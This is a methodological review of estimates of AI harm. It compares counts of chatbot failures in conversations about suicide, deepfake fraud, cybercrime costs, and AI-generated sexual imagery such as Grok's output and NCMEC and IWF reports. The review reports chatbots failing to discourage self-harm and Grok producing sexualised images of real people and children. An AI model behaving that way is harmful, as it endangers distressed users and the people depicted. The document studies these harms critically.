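The researchers' main example asks how many conversations between US users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm went wrong in 2024 and 2025, meaning that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They found no direct count, so they built a Tier 2 estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated weekly US users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the US. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
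2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.
3. They multiplied by the share of responses that fell short in OpenAI's tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
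| Conversations that went wrong (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% | 0.56-fold |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the researchers classify the trend as mitigating. With the rounded growth figures, harm per exposure fell to 1.7 / 3, or about 0.57, of its earlier level. The paper prints the inverted ratio, 3 / 1.7, but its conclusion is right.

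If false positives had inflated OpenAI's figure of 0.15% and the true share of users were 0.056%, the estimate of 4 million failures in 2025 would fall to about 1.5 million. The fall in harm per exposure would stay the same, because the share is used to calculate both harm and exposure. Errors in the third step don't cancel in this way. The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which used deliberately difficult conversations. The calculation assumes that ordinary conversations improved just as much, and that every other company's chatbots did too, even though OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years.

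The 0.15% is also a single figure from October 2025, applied to both years. If people in distress became more likely to turn to chatbots, exposure rose more than threefold. Because the 0.15% is a share of users, the "conversations" are counts of users per week. Someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once, and a conversation that runs over several weeks can count several times.

Mengesha and colleagues used uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, which give a 95% range of about 0.18 to 1.7 for the ratio of new to old harm per exposure, so an increase is possible. Harm per exposure falls by more than 5% in about 82% of random draws and rises in about 14%. The published weights are lower, at 58.6% for mitigating and 9.8% for escalating, because the method shifts weight to "unclassifiable" (31.6%) when the draws differ in direction.

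These percentages look more exact than they are. The researchers describe the uncertainty factors as rough estimates. They also draw harm and exposure independently, although they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate. If user numbers are too high, both figures are too high. Drawing the failure rates instead would keep that shared error out of the ratio, so that its uncertainty reflects, as it should, how well OpenAI's tests represent real conversations.

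The researchers compared their estimate with two incident databases. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and eight and 77 in the OECD's monitor. After removing duplicates and articles about general patterns from the OECD results, they counted one person for 2024 and four for 2025.

They consider the database counts "directionally consistent" with their main estimate, but this is weak confirmation. One of the summaries behind the AI Incident Database's large rise in assessed cases is based on the same OpenAI statement as the main estimate. Most people in the databases died or hurt themselves, whereas the main estimate counts bad responses, most of which may have led to neither.

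### Why attacks and deepfake scams stayed unclassified

For cyberattacks, the researchers asked how many large financial organisations suffered a data breach after an attack that used AI. In Verizon's data, breaches across the financial sector rose by about 40%, from 927 to 1,300, but breaches at organisations known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The organisation's size was not recorded for most of the sector's breaches, so the fall could just reflect who contributed data that year.

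No source separated breaches with AI from those without, so the researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use it. They estimated that there are 1,500 to 2,500 potential target firms worldwide, but could not estimate the number of attacks on them. Nearly all recorded incidents at large firms were breaches, probably because firms handle failed attacks internally.

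The researchers had better figures on harm for deepfake investment scams. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, and losses rose by a factor of 1.3. But the FBI began tagging AI only in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 4,356 tagged complaints. Most of the investment fraud involved cryptocurrency, and the researchers say the FBI associates cryptocurrency scams with synthetic media.

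Multiplying the cryptocurrency complaints by 20 gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. The multiplier comes from a finding, based on FTC surveys, that 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. The Consumer Federation of America cites a figure of 2.6% from the same surveys, but it covers only complaints to government bodies. Using that figure would nearly double the totals. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake.

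Exposure was the greater obstacle because no one counts how many fraudulent investment pitches reach Americans. The number of US adults online, about 249 million, has barely changed since 2023, so using it as the denominator would make any increase in scams look like an increase in danger per pitch. Security companies report steep rises in deepfakes, including a 1,300% increase in attempts against call centres, but those figures cover other targets. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that pitches are growing faster than victims, which would make the trend mitigating, but they leave it unclassified because this is only a guess.

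## Comparing sources whose biases differ

To scale up a source's count, an analyst needs to know how much the source misses. When nobody knows that, the analyst can still learn something by comparing the source with others that have different biases. Epidemiologists call this triangulation, which *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines as integrating results from several approaches whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. The paper is about the causes of disease, but its rules also suit counting.

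The approaches must answer the same question. The analyst should name the main biases of each and, where possible, say in advance which way they push the result. The comparison works best when the biases push in opposite directions. For example, researchers might compare what bowel cancer patients and healthy people remember about a suspected cause. Patients tend to over-report exposures they have heard are dangerous, which exaggerates the risk. Comparing the patients with people who have other cancers largely removes that bias, but it understates the risk if the exposure also causes those cancers. If both comparisons give similar answers, neither bias is likely to be large.

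Agreement between sources is weak evidence when their errors are related. Lawlor and colleagues warn against comparing a trial of statins with a study of genes that act on the same pathway as statins, because any side effects of that pathway would bias both results. Running several statistical methods on one dataset doesn't count as triangulation either.

Disagreement between sources can also be useful. Three kinds of study found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease, but the effect was smallest in drug trials, larger in studies that followed people over time, and largest in genetic studies. The known biases couldn't explain this order, because they should have exaggerated the first two results but not the genetic one. Length of exposure could explain it, since exposure averaged 4.6 years in the trials, 13.2 years in the follow-up studies and about 55 years (participants' whole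 lives so far) in the genetic studies.

The table applies the same approach to three figures for AI in fraud.

| Source | AI's share | What makes it too low | What makes it too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | 2.2% of complaints | Victims who don't notice or mention AI | Scams that only advertise AI; victims who used a chatbot to check an offer |
| Gallup's survey | 12% of scams | Victims who don't notice AI | Victims who guess |
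| Barracuda's email data | 14% of business email compromise | AI text the detector or filter misses | Human writing that has come to resemble AI text |

Each figure has errors in both directions, so the true value isn't certain to lie between any two of them. The FBI and Gallup figures also both depend on victims noticing AI, so even if both had come out at 2%, victims could have missed most of it. The email detector doesn't depend on victims, so it is a better check on these two figures than they are on each other, but it covers only one kind of fraud.

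*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing approaches in advance so that they complement one another. Researchers studying AI harm, however, have mostly had to compare figures that organisations had already collected for other purposes.

### Police records and victim surveys

Criminologists have made such comparisons for much longer. In the US, the FBI compiles records of crimes known to the police, while the National Crime Victimization Survey has collected data from households since 1972 on crimes they did and didn't report. It now includes about 240,000 interviews a year. The National Academies' *Combining Multiple Data Sources to Measure Crime* (2023) describes what each source covers.

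| | In the victim survey | Not in the victim survey |
|---|---|---|
| In police records | Reported crimes against people aged 12 or over in ordinary households | Homicides; reported crimes against businesses, young children, homeless people and people in institutions |
| Not in police records | Unreported crimes against people aged 12 or over in ordinary households | Unreported crimes against the groups above; crimes nobody recognises |

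Combining the two sources can't recover unrecognised crimes, such as the chapter's example of a romance scam in which neither the victim nor the police realise that anything illegal has happened.

The chapter describes several ways to combine the sources. The survey is too small to give reliable figures for every state, so statisticians predict them from police counts and census data. Another proposal would add a random sample of victims from police records to the household sample, giving interviewers many more victims to interview. This would have helped Gallup, since few of its respondents could describe a scam that had been reported to a federal agency.

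Researchers can also check records against each other. One team reread police reports on violence between partners and found alcohol or drug use in 26% of incidents, while the versions sent to the FBI recorded it in 12%. Reviewers could test the FBI's AI tag the same way, by rereading a random sample of full complaints.

When two sources disagree, the mismatch alone doesn't show which is wrong. In 2011, the victimisation survey estimated 244,190 rapes and sexual assaults, while another national survey estimated 1,929,000 rape victims. The first survey used two general questions about unwanted sexual activity, and the second used questions about many specific acts. An analyst's estimate of how much the police miss would depend heavily on which survey they compared with police records.

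### Five measures of violence in Islington

Buil-Gil, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Measurements of Violent Crime in Local Communities*, compared five sources across the 16 wards of Islington, a London borough. One was a simulation that applied national victimisation patterns to local census data. They calculated each rate twice, first using the number of residents and then using the "workday population", which includes everyone who lives or works in a ward.

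| Source | Violent crimes per 1,000 residents | Per 1,000 workday population |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 99.8 | 84.5 |
| Police records | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| Police attitudes survey | 13.1 | 10.8 |
| Islington Crime Survey | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Ambulance callouts | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Changing the denominator did not bring the rates closer together. The highest is still more than 20 times the lowest, partly because ambulances attend only serious injuries and the police survey lets each respondent describe only one incident.

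The sources did agree more about which wards are violent when rates were based on the workday population instead of residents. With residents as the denominator, only two of the ten correlations between sources were statistically significant, and some were negative. With the workday population, all ten were positive and four were significant. The correlation between police and ambulance data was 0.67. Buil-Gil and colleagues explain that police and ambulance data record where violence happens, while surveys record where victims live, and that people who work in an area are at risk there too.

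However, part of the improvement may be artificial. Switching denominators multiplies all five of a ward's rates by the same number, so the sources can agree more without any of them becoming more accurate. If three times as many people live or work in a ward as live there, all five rates fall by two-thirds, and the ward is more likely to rank as safe in all five sources. In four of the five sources, the two southern wards with the largest workday populations did have the lowest rates.

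Sources on AI harm can assign the same incident to different places. An AI company's records may place a scam in Cambodia, where the account holder works, while the FBI places it in Ohio, where the victim lives. Dividing each source's count of scams in a country by the number of internet users there would not make the counts comparable.

### Correcting police records with a survey

Police records make arrests look more likely than they are, because they leave out crimes that nobody reported. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, correct for this in two steps:

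1. They use the victimisation survey to estimate the chance that the police hear about a crime, given its type, any injury or weapon, the victim's relationship to the offender, and other details.
2. They apply these chances to the crimes in police records. A recorded crime with a one-in-four chance of reaching the police counts as four crimes. Adding these up gives the estimated total, and dividing arrests by that total gives the arrest rate for all crimes.

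Suppose the police record 100 assaults that caused injury and 100 that didn't, and make 90 arrests. The apparent arrest rate is 45%. If victims report 80% of assaults with injuries and 40% of the others to the police, the true number of assaults is 125 + 250, or 375, and the true arrest rate is 24%.

An older method from 1979 used a single reporting rate for each combination of crime type and offender's race. That fails when the survey and the police records contain different mixes of crimes. If half of the assaults in the survey caused injury, the average reporting rate would be 60%, and the estimated total would be 333 instead of 375. In the real data, the victim knew the offender in about 60% of aggravated assaults in the survey but in 85% of those in the police records.

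Correcting for crimes the police did not know about lowered the arrest rates considerably. For violent crimes, the rate fell from 49% to an estimated 21% when the offender was white, and from 37% to 17% when the offender was Black. For sex offences, which victims seldom report, it fell from 24% to 5% when the offender was white.

Unlike capture-recapture, this method doesn't require matching individual cases across lists. But it assumes that crimes with the same recorded details are equally likely to be reported in both datasets, and that every kind of crime has some chance of being reported. Fogliato and colleagues had no detailed data on location, so they may have missed differences between neighbourhoods.

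An equivalent for AI scams would need a survey that asked victims about the type of scam, the loss, their age, whether they complained to the FBI and whether they mentioned AI. It would also need individual FBI complaints with the same details. The details matter because a federally reported loss of less than $125 would represent about 33 scams at Gallup's reporting rates, while one of $2,000 or more would represent only five.

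The survey would have to be far larger than Gallup's. Fogliato and colleagues used 11,145 single-offender incidents from a survey. Gallup found 472 scams among 5,173 adults, so finding 11,145 would take a survey of about 122,000. If AI was involved in 12% of the 59 federally reported scams in Gallup's sample, only about seven respondents could help estimate how often victims mention AI.

A larger sample wouldn't help with victims who never noticed the AI, because weighting can't correct for a group that is absent from the records. Investigators would have to examine the messages or recordings from a random sample of scams.

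### Adding up the cost of cybercrime

Sometimes no single source covers the whole harm, so researchers add several together. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate covers all cybercrime, including online fraud, and is meant as a baseline for judging how much AI adds.

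| Part | Starting figure | Adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations' losses and response costs | $726 per UK business | × 3 for incidents other than the worst; × 1.4 million businesses; × 1.8 to include government; × 32 for the world | $176 billion, rounded to $200 billion |
| Individuals' losses | $49 per US adult from six crimes | × 1.25 for inflation; ÷ 30% to include other crimes; × 267 million adults; × 3.8 for the world | $207 billion, rounded to $200 billion |
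| Spending on defence | About $200 billion in cybersecurity sales | Half removed as response costs already counted | $100 billion |

The $726 comes from a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the past year, 43% had suffered a breach or attack, 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome, and the worst incident cost the affected businesses £8,260 on average. The survey didn't cover the cost of other incidents, so the factor of three is a judgement. Lukosiute and colleagues consider values from one, if only the worst incident cost anything, to about 20, if every attack cost as much as the worst. That range would put the organisations' part between $59 billion and $1.2 trillion, though Lukosiute and colleagues think the true figure is closer to the low end.

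The $49 comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans. Bank and card fraud accounts for 78% of it, although only about 1.1% of respondents, or about 108 people, lost money that way. Some may have recovered their money later.

The 30% is another weak point because it dates from 2019, when the six surveyed crimes made up that share of cybercrimes against individuals in FBI complaints. By 2024 the share had fallen to 14%. The GovAI report lists 14% in its table but divides by 30% in its formula. Dividing by 14% would raise individuals' estimated losses to $444 billion and the overall total to nearly $750 billion.

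The three parts measure different costs, so adding them together doesn't test any of them. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore make a separate estimate as a check, using the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024. Scaling that up to the world gives about $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses, and $70 billion if they report 90%. Almost any plausible estimate would fall within that range. Both the main estimate and the check also assume that each country's losses are proportional to its economy. If that is wrong, both could be wrong in the same direction.

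Gallup's survey does little to confirm the GovAI estimate, because the surveys behind the two figures mostly counted different crimes. Bank and card fraud dominates the GovAI figure, while Gallup left out most card fraud. Their totals for American individuals' losses happen to be similar, at about $54 billion for the GovAI method before scaling to the world and $68 billion for Gallup.

Other estimates can't be compared because they measure different things. In 2018, RAND published three models whose estimates of the cost of cybercrime ranged from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues regard these as estimates of what attackers could destroy rather than what they do destroy. One model treats every asset, including cornfields, as vulnerable.

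If AI raised cybercrime costs by 20%, it would add about $100 billion a year, which some AI companies have treated as catastrophic in their safety policies. The 90% interval for total cybercrime costs is nine times as wide as that increase, so Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that researchers can't detect it from total costs. They propose that a standing panel of experts look for changes in several indicators, including AI-written code in malware and the demand for workers in scam centres. These indicators would have different biases, so a rise in all of them would be more convincing than a rise in one.

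### Bounds when no correction is credible

An analyst who doesn't trust any correction can still calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Manski and Molinari did this in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), early in the pandemic, when most people had not been tested. They combined test data from Illinois, New York and Italy with assumptions they considered credible about untested people and test accuracy. They concluded that infections might be much more common than reported, and that the share of infected Italians who died was much lower than reported.

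The same method works for scams, using Gallup's 7% rate of reporting to federal law enforcement and the 2.2% of FBI complaints that mention AI. If that 2.2% is right for reported scams, then:

AI's share of all scams = 7% × 2.2% + 93% × AI's share of unreported scams

AI's share of unreported scams could be from 0% to 100%, so its share of all scams is between 0.15% and about 93%. This range is as wide as the share of scams that go unreported, so a larger sample of complaints would not narrow it. Banks learn of 55% of scams, so if they accurately recorded which ones involved AI, the range would shrink to 45 percentage points.

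Even a range of 0.15% to 93% is too narrow if complaints don't reliably show whether AI was used. If victims who mention AI are always correct but others often fail to notice it, the upper limit rises to 100%. If mentions of AI can also be wrong, the lower limit falls to zero.

Narrowing the range requires further assumptions. The table's last two rows use Gallup's 12% instead of the FBI's 2.2% because Gallup also asked about unreported scams.

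| Assumption | AI's share of scams |
|---|---|
| FBI figure is right for reported scams | 0.15% to 93% |
| Also, AI is no more common in unreported scams | 0.15% to 2.2% |
| Also, AI is between half and twice as common in unreported scams | 1.2% to 4.2% |
| Gallup: at least 30% of AI scam victims recognise it; at most 10% of others wrongly name it | 2.2% to 40% |
| Gallup: at least 50% recognise it; at most 5% of others wrongly name it | 7.4% to 24% |

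AI is plausibly between half and twice as common in unreported scams as in reported ones. Victims report large losses more often, but nobody has shown that AI scams differ greatly in size from others. The narrow range of 1.2% to 4.2% also depends on the FBI's figure being right, which is hard to accept given how rarely victims of business email compromise mention AI.

The Gallup rows assume less about victims, but their limits are still guesses. The last row is more believable for deepfakes and cloned voices than for all AI use. Allowing for sampling error widens its range to about 4% to 30%.

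Bounds can also show that an assumption is wrong. The ranges of 0.15% to 2.2% and 7.4% to 24% don't overlap, even after allowing for sampling error, so the assumptions behind them can't all be true of the same scams. The most doubtful assumption is that complaints mention AI whenever scammers used it.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying Manski's bounds to databases of AI incidents. Gallup provides an estimate of how many scams go unreported, but incident databases have no equivalent. Without a limit on the number of missing incidents, the total has no upper bound.

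## Sexual images made with AI, counted from every side

Sexual images made with AI have many more sources of data than most kinds of AI harm, which have only two or three. Researchers have sampled what one chatbot posted in public, companies report suspected child abuse images to a national clearing house, analysts search the web for them, and victims contact helplines and answer surveys. The resulting figures range from a few hundred to three million, mostly because they count different things.

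### Images that Grok posted in public

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people and posted them on the social network X. According to The Independent, X introduced a feature for altering real photos on December 29, restricted it to paying users on January 9, and added technical limits on using it to undress people in photos on January 14. Anyone could see the posts, so outsiders could count them without access to xAI's logs.

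The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. It found that about 65% were sexualised and identified 101 sexualised images of children (The New York Times, 2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the exact number of sexualised images in the sample, 12,995, and notes that the classification was AI-assisted. Extrapolating to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in total, the Center estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, including more than 23,000 of children.

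Random sampling error hardly affects the larger figure. The margin of error on the 65% share is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images. Classifier errors wouldn't change the figure much either, because sexualised images were so common. If the classifier was right about 90% of sexualised images and 90% of the others, the true share would be 69%.

The estimate for children is much less certain. Random variation alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and if the classifier wrongly flagged one image in 400, those errors would account for about half of the 101 cases. Having people check each flagged image could remove those errors, but it would not recover images that the classifier missed.

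The New York Times made its own estimate, which The Decoder reports as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women from Grok in nine days. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7, one to find images containing women and the other to judge whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The estimate is more than three times the number of images analysed, so the newspaper must have scaled up its findings.

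Booth cites a third estimate, 6,700 sexualised images an hour, but doesn't say who produced the estimate or how long that rate lasted. The table converts the other figures to hourly rates.

| Estimate | Whom the images show | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate cited by Booth | Not specified | 6,700 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Women | Just under 7,600 |
| The New York Times | Women | 8,300 |
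| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Anyone | 11,400 |

The Center's total of 3 million is higher than the other estimate of 1.8 million largely because it covers two more days and includes images of men and children. Its figure for women alone is almost two million, and the two hourly rates for women differ by only about 10%. This agreement is fairly good evidence about the volume of images, although both teams relied on AI classifiers, which could have made similar mistakes.

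Neither total counts the people harmed, since one person may appear in hundreds of images. The Center also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so the three million could include images of invented people and of users who altered their own photos. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* nevertheless presents the estimate as a measure of "nonconsensual sexual images of real people".

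The estimate also counts images rather than views, so an image that nobody opened adds as much to the Center's total as one that went viral. The total leaves out images users made in the standalone Grok app, which reportedly kept producing undressed images of real people after X restricted the feature, according to Engadget.

Booth reports that xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but includes no company response to the estimate. xAI could resolve much of the uncertainty with its own logs, which should show how many requests started from an uploaded photo and how many different photos users uploaded.

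### Reports to the US national center

US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2023, NCMEC has tracked which reports to its CyberTipline have a link to generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

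Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data intended for training its models for matches with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. According to Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports were AI-related only because Amazon found the files while building AI.

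In September 2025, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) announced that AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, a 64-fold rise. Stanford CIS notes that the announcement didn't explain what the number meant. The public learned several months later, from Bloomberg, that about 380,000 of those reports were Amazon's. Without them, the rise was about ninefold.

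Amazon's reports are also a poor measure of older kinds of abuse. The company told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Nearly all the files came from outside sources such as public web pages. NewsX's *How did Amazon detect so much child sexual abuse material* adds that Amazon deliberately over-reports to avoid missing anything, which can produce many false positives. The number of reports therefore depends on how much web data Amazon scanned and how loose its matching was.

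NCMEC divides the rest of the 2025 reports by how AI was involved.

| What the report concerns | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that companies identified in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users who had AI alter or otherwise engage with an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
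| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how it was used | 133,000 |

These figures are rounded minimums, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 into 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made material. These reports are the best measure of offending in the data but only 12% of the headline total. Most of them come from the category with no text prompt, where it is hardest to tell what the user wanted.

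The trend also depends on which total is used. Reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 if Amazon's are included and about sixfold if they are not. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) uses the smaller total and warns that many of the reports do not establish AI's role. Comparing the 182,000 with the 67,000 reports from 2024 would show only a 2.7-fold rise, but the 2024 figure includes every kind of AI-related report.

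Even the sixfold rise is uncertain. Amazon set up its reporting channel in 2024, and about 60,000 of that year's 67,000 reports arrived in the second half. If many of these were Amazon's, the rise in other reports was larger than sixfold. But other companies may simply have started looking harder, as Anthropic did when it added classifiers in 2025.

The reports also don't show how much of this happens in the United States. Across the whole CyberTipline in 2025, 77% of reports involved uploads by users in other countries, 9% came from the US, and the rest had no known origin. Dividing the AI-related total by the number of American internet users would therefore give a meaningless rate.

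NCMEC also lists 12 companies for which more than half of reports were too vague to show where the offence occurred. They include Amazon, xAI, the companion chatbot company Character Technologies and the image generator company Invoke AI. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026. If better reports let its staff sort more of the vague cases, the number of known offenders will rise even if offending doesn't.

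NCMEC also counts files. Its staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies marked just over 11,000 in the same period, at most 7% as many, although the reporting form has had a box for this since October 2023. NCMEC's staff can miss AI images too, so their count is probably also too low.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

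The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed. Its 17 analysts search for material themselves and respond to public reports, according to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. Their counts can therefore include material that companies haven't reported, but they depend on what the analysts choose to search.

IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that its analysts recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 4,586, or 1%, were AI-generated. UK law treats an AI image as a photograph if it is too realistic to tell apart from one, and the 4,586 includes only images that meet this test. The analysts classed another 81 AI images, less realistic but still illegal, as prohibited material.

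Judging an image realistic doesn't establish that AI made it. *'Infinite violations'* (Desmarais, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that analysts use: obvious mistakes in the image, a victim's statement that it is AI, and information from the creator about how they made it. Analysts also used to recognise AI images by their polished, airbrushed look. IWF says this no longer worked in 2025, because many AI images had become grainy and badly lit like ordinary photographs.

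The 1% figure is therefore likely to be too low, and increasingly so as image generators improve. If 1% of the images that analysts took for ordinary photographs were AI-made, the true number would be about 9,000, nearly double the published one. Analysts are less likely to mistake an ordinary photograph for an AI-made image, because they look for positive evidence of AI.

NCMEC's figures are consistent with a similarly low share. Its staff categorised 158,000 AI files over three years. Even if they had categorised them all in 2025, those files would be only about 1% of the 14.6 million that NCMEC labelled that year. But both organisations rely on reviewers to recognise AI files, so the similar shares don't show that either has found most of them.

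IWF publishes its counts in several units that have grown at very different rates, so the apparent growth of the problem depends on the unit used. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) refers to reports containing realistic AI material, which rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos for 2025, which Desmarais says was a rise of 14%. If all the files came from those reports, the average number per report fell from about 36 to 16.

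*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), an article by the news site bdnews24.com, gives 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in IWF's annual data, but the difference hardly matters. The 40% figure understates the increase because it compares six months with a full year. Analysts found images 2.8 times as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

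However, 2025 may be an unusually low starting point. The 14% rise implies that IWF counted about 7,000 AI images and videos in 2024. Unless more than a third of those were videos, the number of still images fell in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that producers may have moved from images to video as open-source video models spread. It also says the total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

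Desmarais reports that the analysts do not go behind payment walls or into encrypted spaces, and that IWF considers its evidence "a partial view". The evidence therefore largely omits producers who sell their images or share them in private groups. Some producers also make large sets of images of the same child, so the number of images is not a guide to the number of children.

### What victims report

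IWF also runs Report Remove with the counselling service Childline. Under-18s can use this British helpline to report sexual images of themselves and try to stop them spreading. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 397 reports with at least one suspected fake in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026.

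"Fake" is the child's judgement, and it includes images edited without AI. IWF's analysts confirm whether an image meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, but not whether AI made it. At least one image met that definition in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports. Still, a child is in a good position to know that a nude image is fake, because they know whether they posed for it. Scam victims have no comparable way to recognise a cloned voice or an AI-written email.

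The rate of reports about suspected fakes slightly more than doubled between 2025 and early 2026. Part of the increase could reflect more young people using the helpline or noticing the new option. IWF counted 1,894 Report Remove submissions in 2025, so about one in five involved a suspected fake. If total submissions grew at the same pace in 2026, that share would be unchanged.

Surveys produce much higher figures. A study by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol covered 11 countries. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) says that at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, the rate was one in 25. The 1.2 million must be extrapolated from a sample, since no survey interviews that many children.

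False positives could not easily explain a rate as high as one in 25. If 1% of unaffected children wrongly reported being affected, they would account for only about a quarter of the cases. The survey misses children who never learned that a deepfake existed, and some who knew but were too ashamed to say so.

Adults report similar rates, but they were asked a broader question. In Australia, 3.7% of adults said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, a figure that includes people who had only been threatened with it. Adults may also be recalling something from several years ago, whereas the children's figure covers one year.

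Few of these cases reach the news. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children and classified 316 as sexualisation and 131 as sexual exploitation. In one of the incidents, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nudes of several classmates in 2023. The researchers warn that their figures cover only what the public hears about and don't measure how often children are harmed.

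### Which gaps the units explain

The table lists the main counts in order of stage, from the model's output to news coverage.

| Source | Stage | Unit | Figure | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Output posted on X | Image | 3 million in 11 days | Too high for images made without consent; too low for AI tools in general |
| The New York Times | Output posted on X | Image of a woman | 1.8 million in 9 days | Same as above |
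| NCMEC, all AI-related reports | Report, mostly from a company | Report | 1.5 million in 2025 | Far too high for offending with AI |
| NCMEC, offenders only | Report, mostly from a company | Report | 182,000 in 2025 | Unclear: repeated reports raise it; vague reports and undetected offenders lower it |
| NCMEC, files its staff identified | Review of reported files | Image or video | 158,000 in 2023–2025 | Too low |
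| IWF, figure given by bdnews24.com | Discovery online | Image | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | Too low |
| NCMEC, identified victims | Identification of a victim | Child | 275 by the end of 2025 | Far too low |
| IWF, Report Remove | Victim's report | Report | 420 in the first half of 2026 | Far too low for victims, despite including some images edited without AI |
| UNICEF | Victim's survey answer | Child | 1.2 million in a year, in 11 countries | Unclear: mistaken answers raise it; unaware or silent victims lower it |
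| Jiao and colleagues | News coverage | Incident | 316 cases of sexualisation | Far too low |

Several of the largest gaps between the counts come from differences in units and definitions. The two Grok totals nearly agree once they cover the same people and the same length of time. Most of the difference between 1.5 million and 182,000 is files Amazon found in training data. IWF's 491 reports, 4,586 images and 8,029 files all come from the same year's work.

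The gap between Grok's output and IWF's count is harder to explain. The Center estimated that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, five times as many as the AI images IWF counted in all of 2025. Many of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition that IWF applies. But if only a fifth did, Grok alone would have matched IWF's yearly count in those 11 days. That would mean IWF's analysts find only a small part of what exists, which is plausible for a team of 17. Someone could check what share meets the definition by applying it to the Center's 101 images.

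The gap between surveys and victims' reports also remains. UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million children is more than 4,000 times NCMEC's 275 identified victims. Both figures count children, but they cover different countries and periods, and identifying a victim takes far more than a survey answer. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to victims who told no one.

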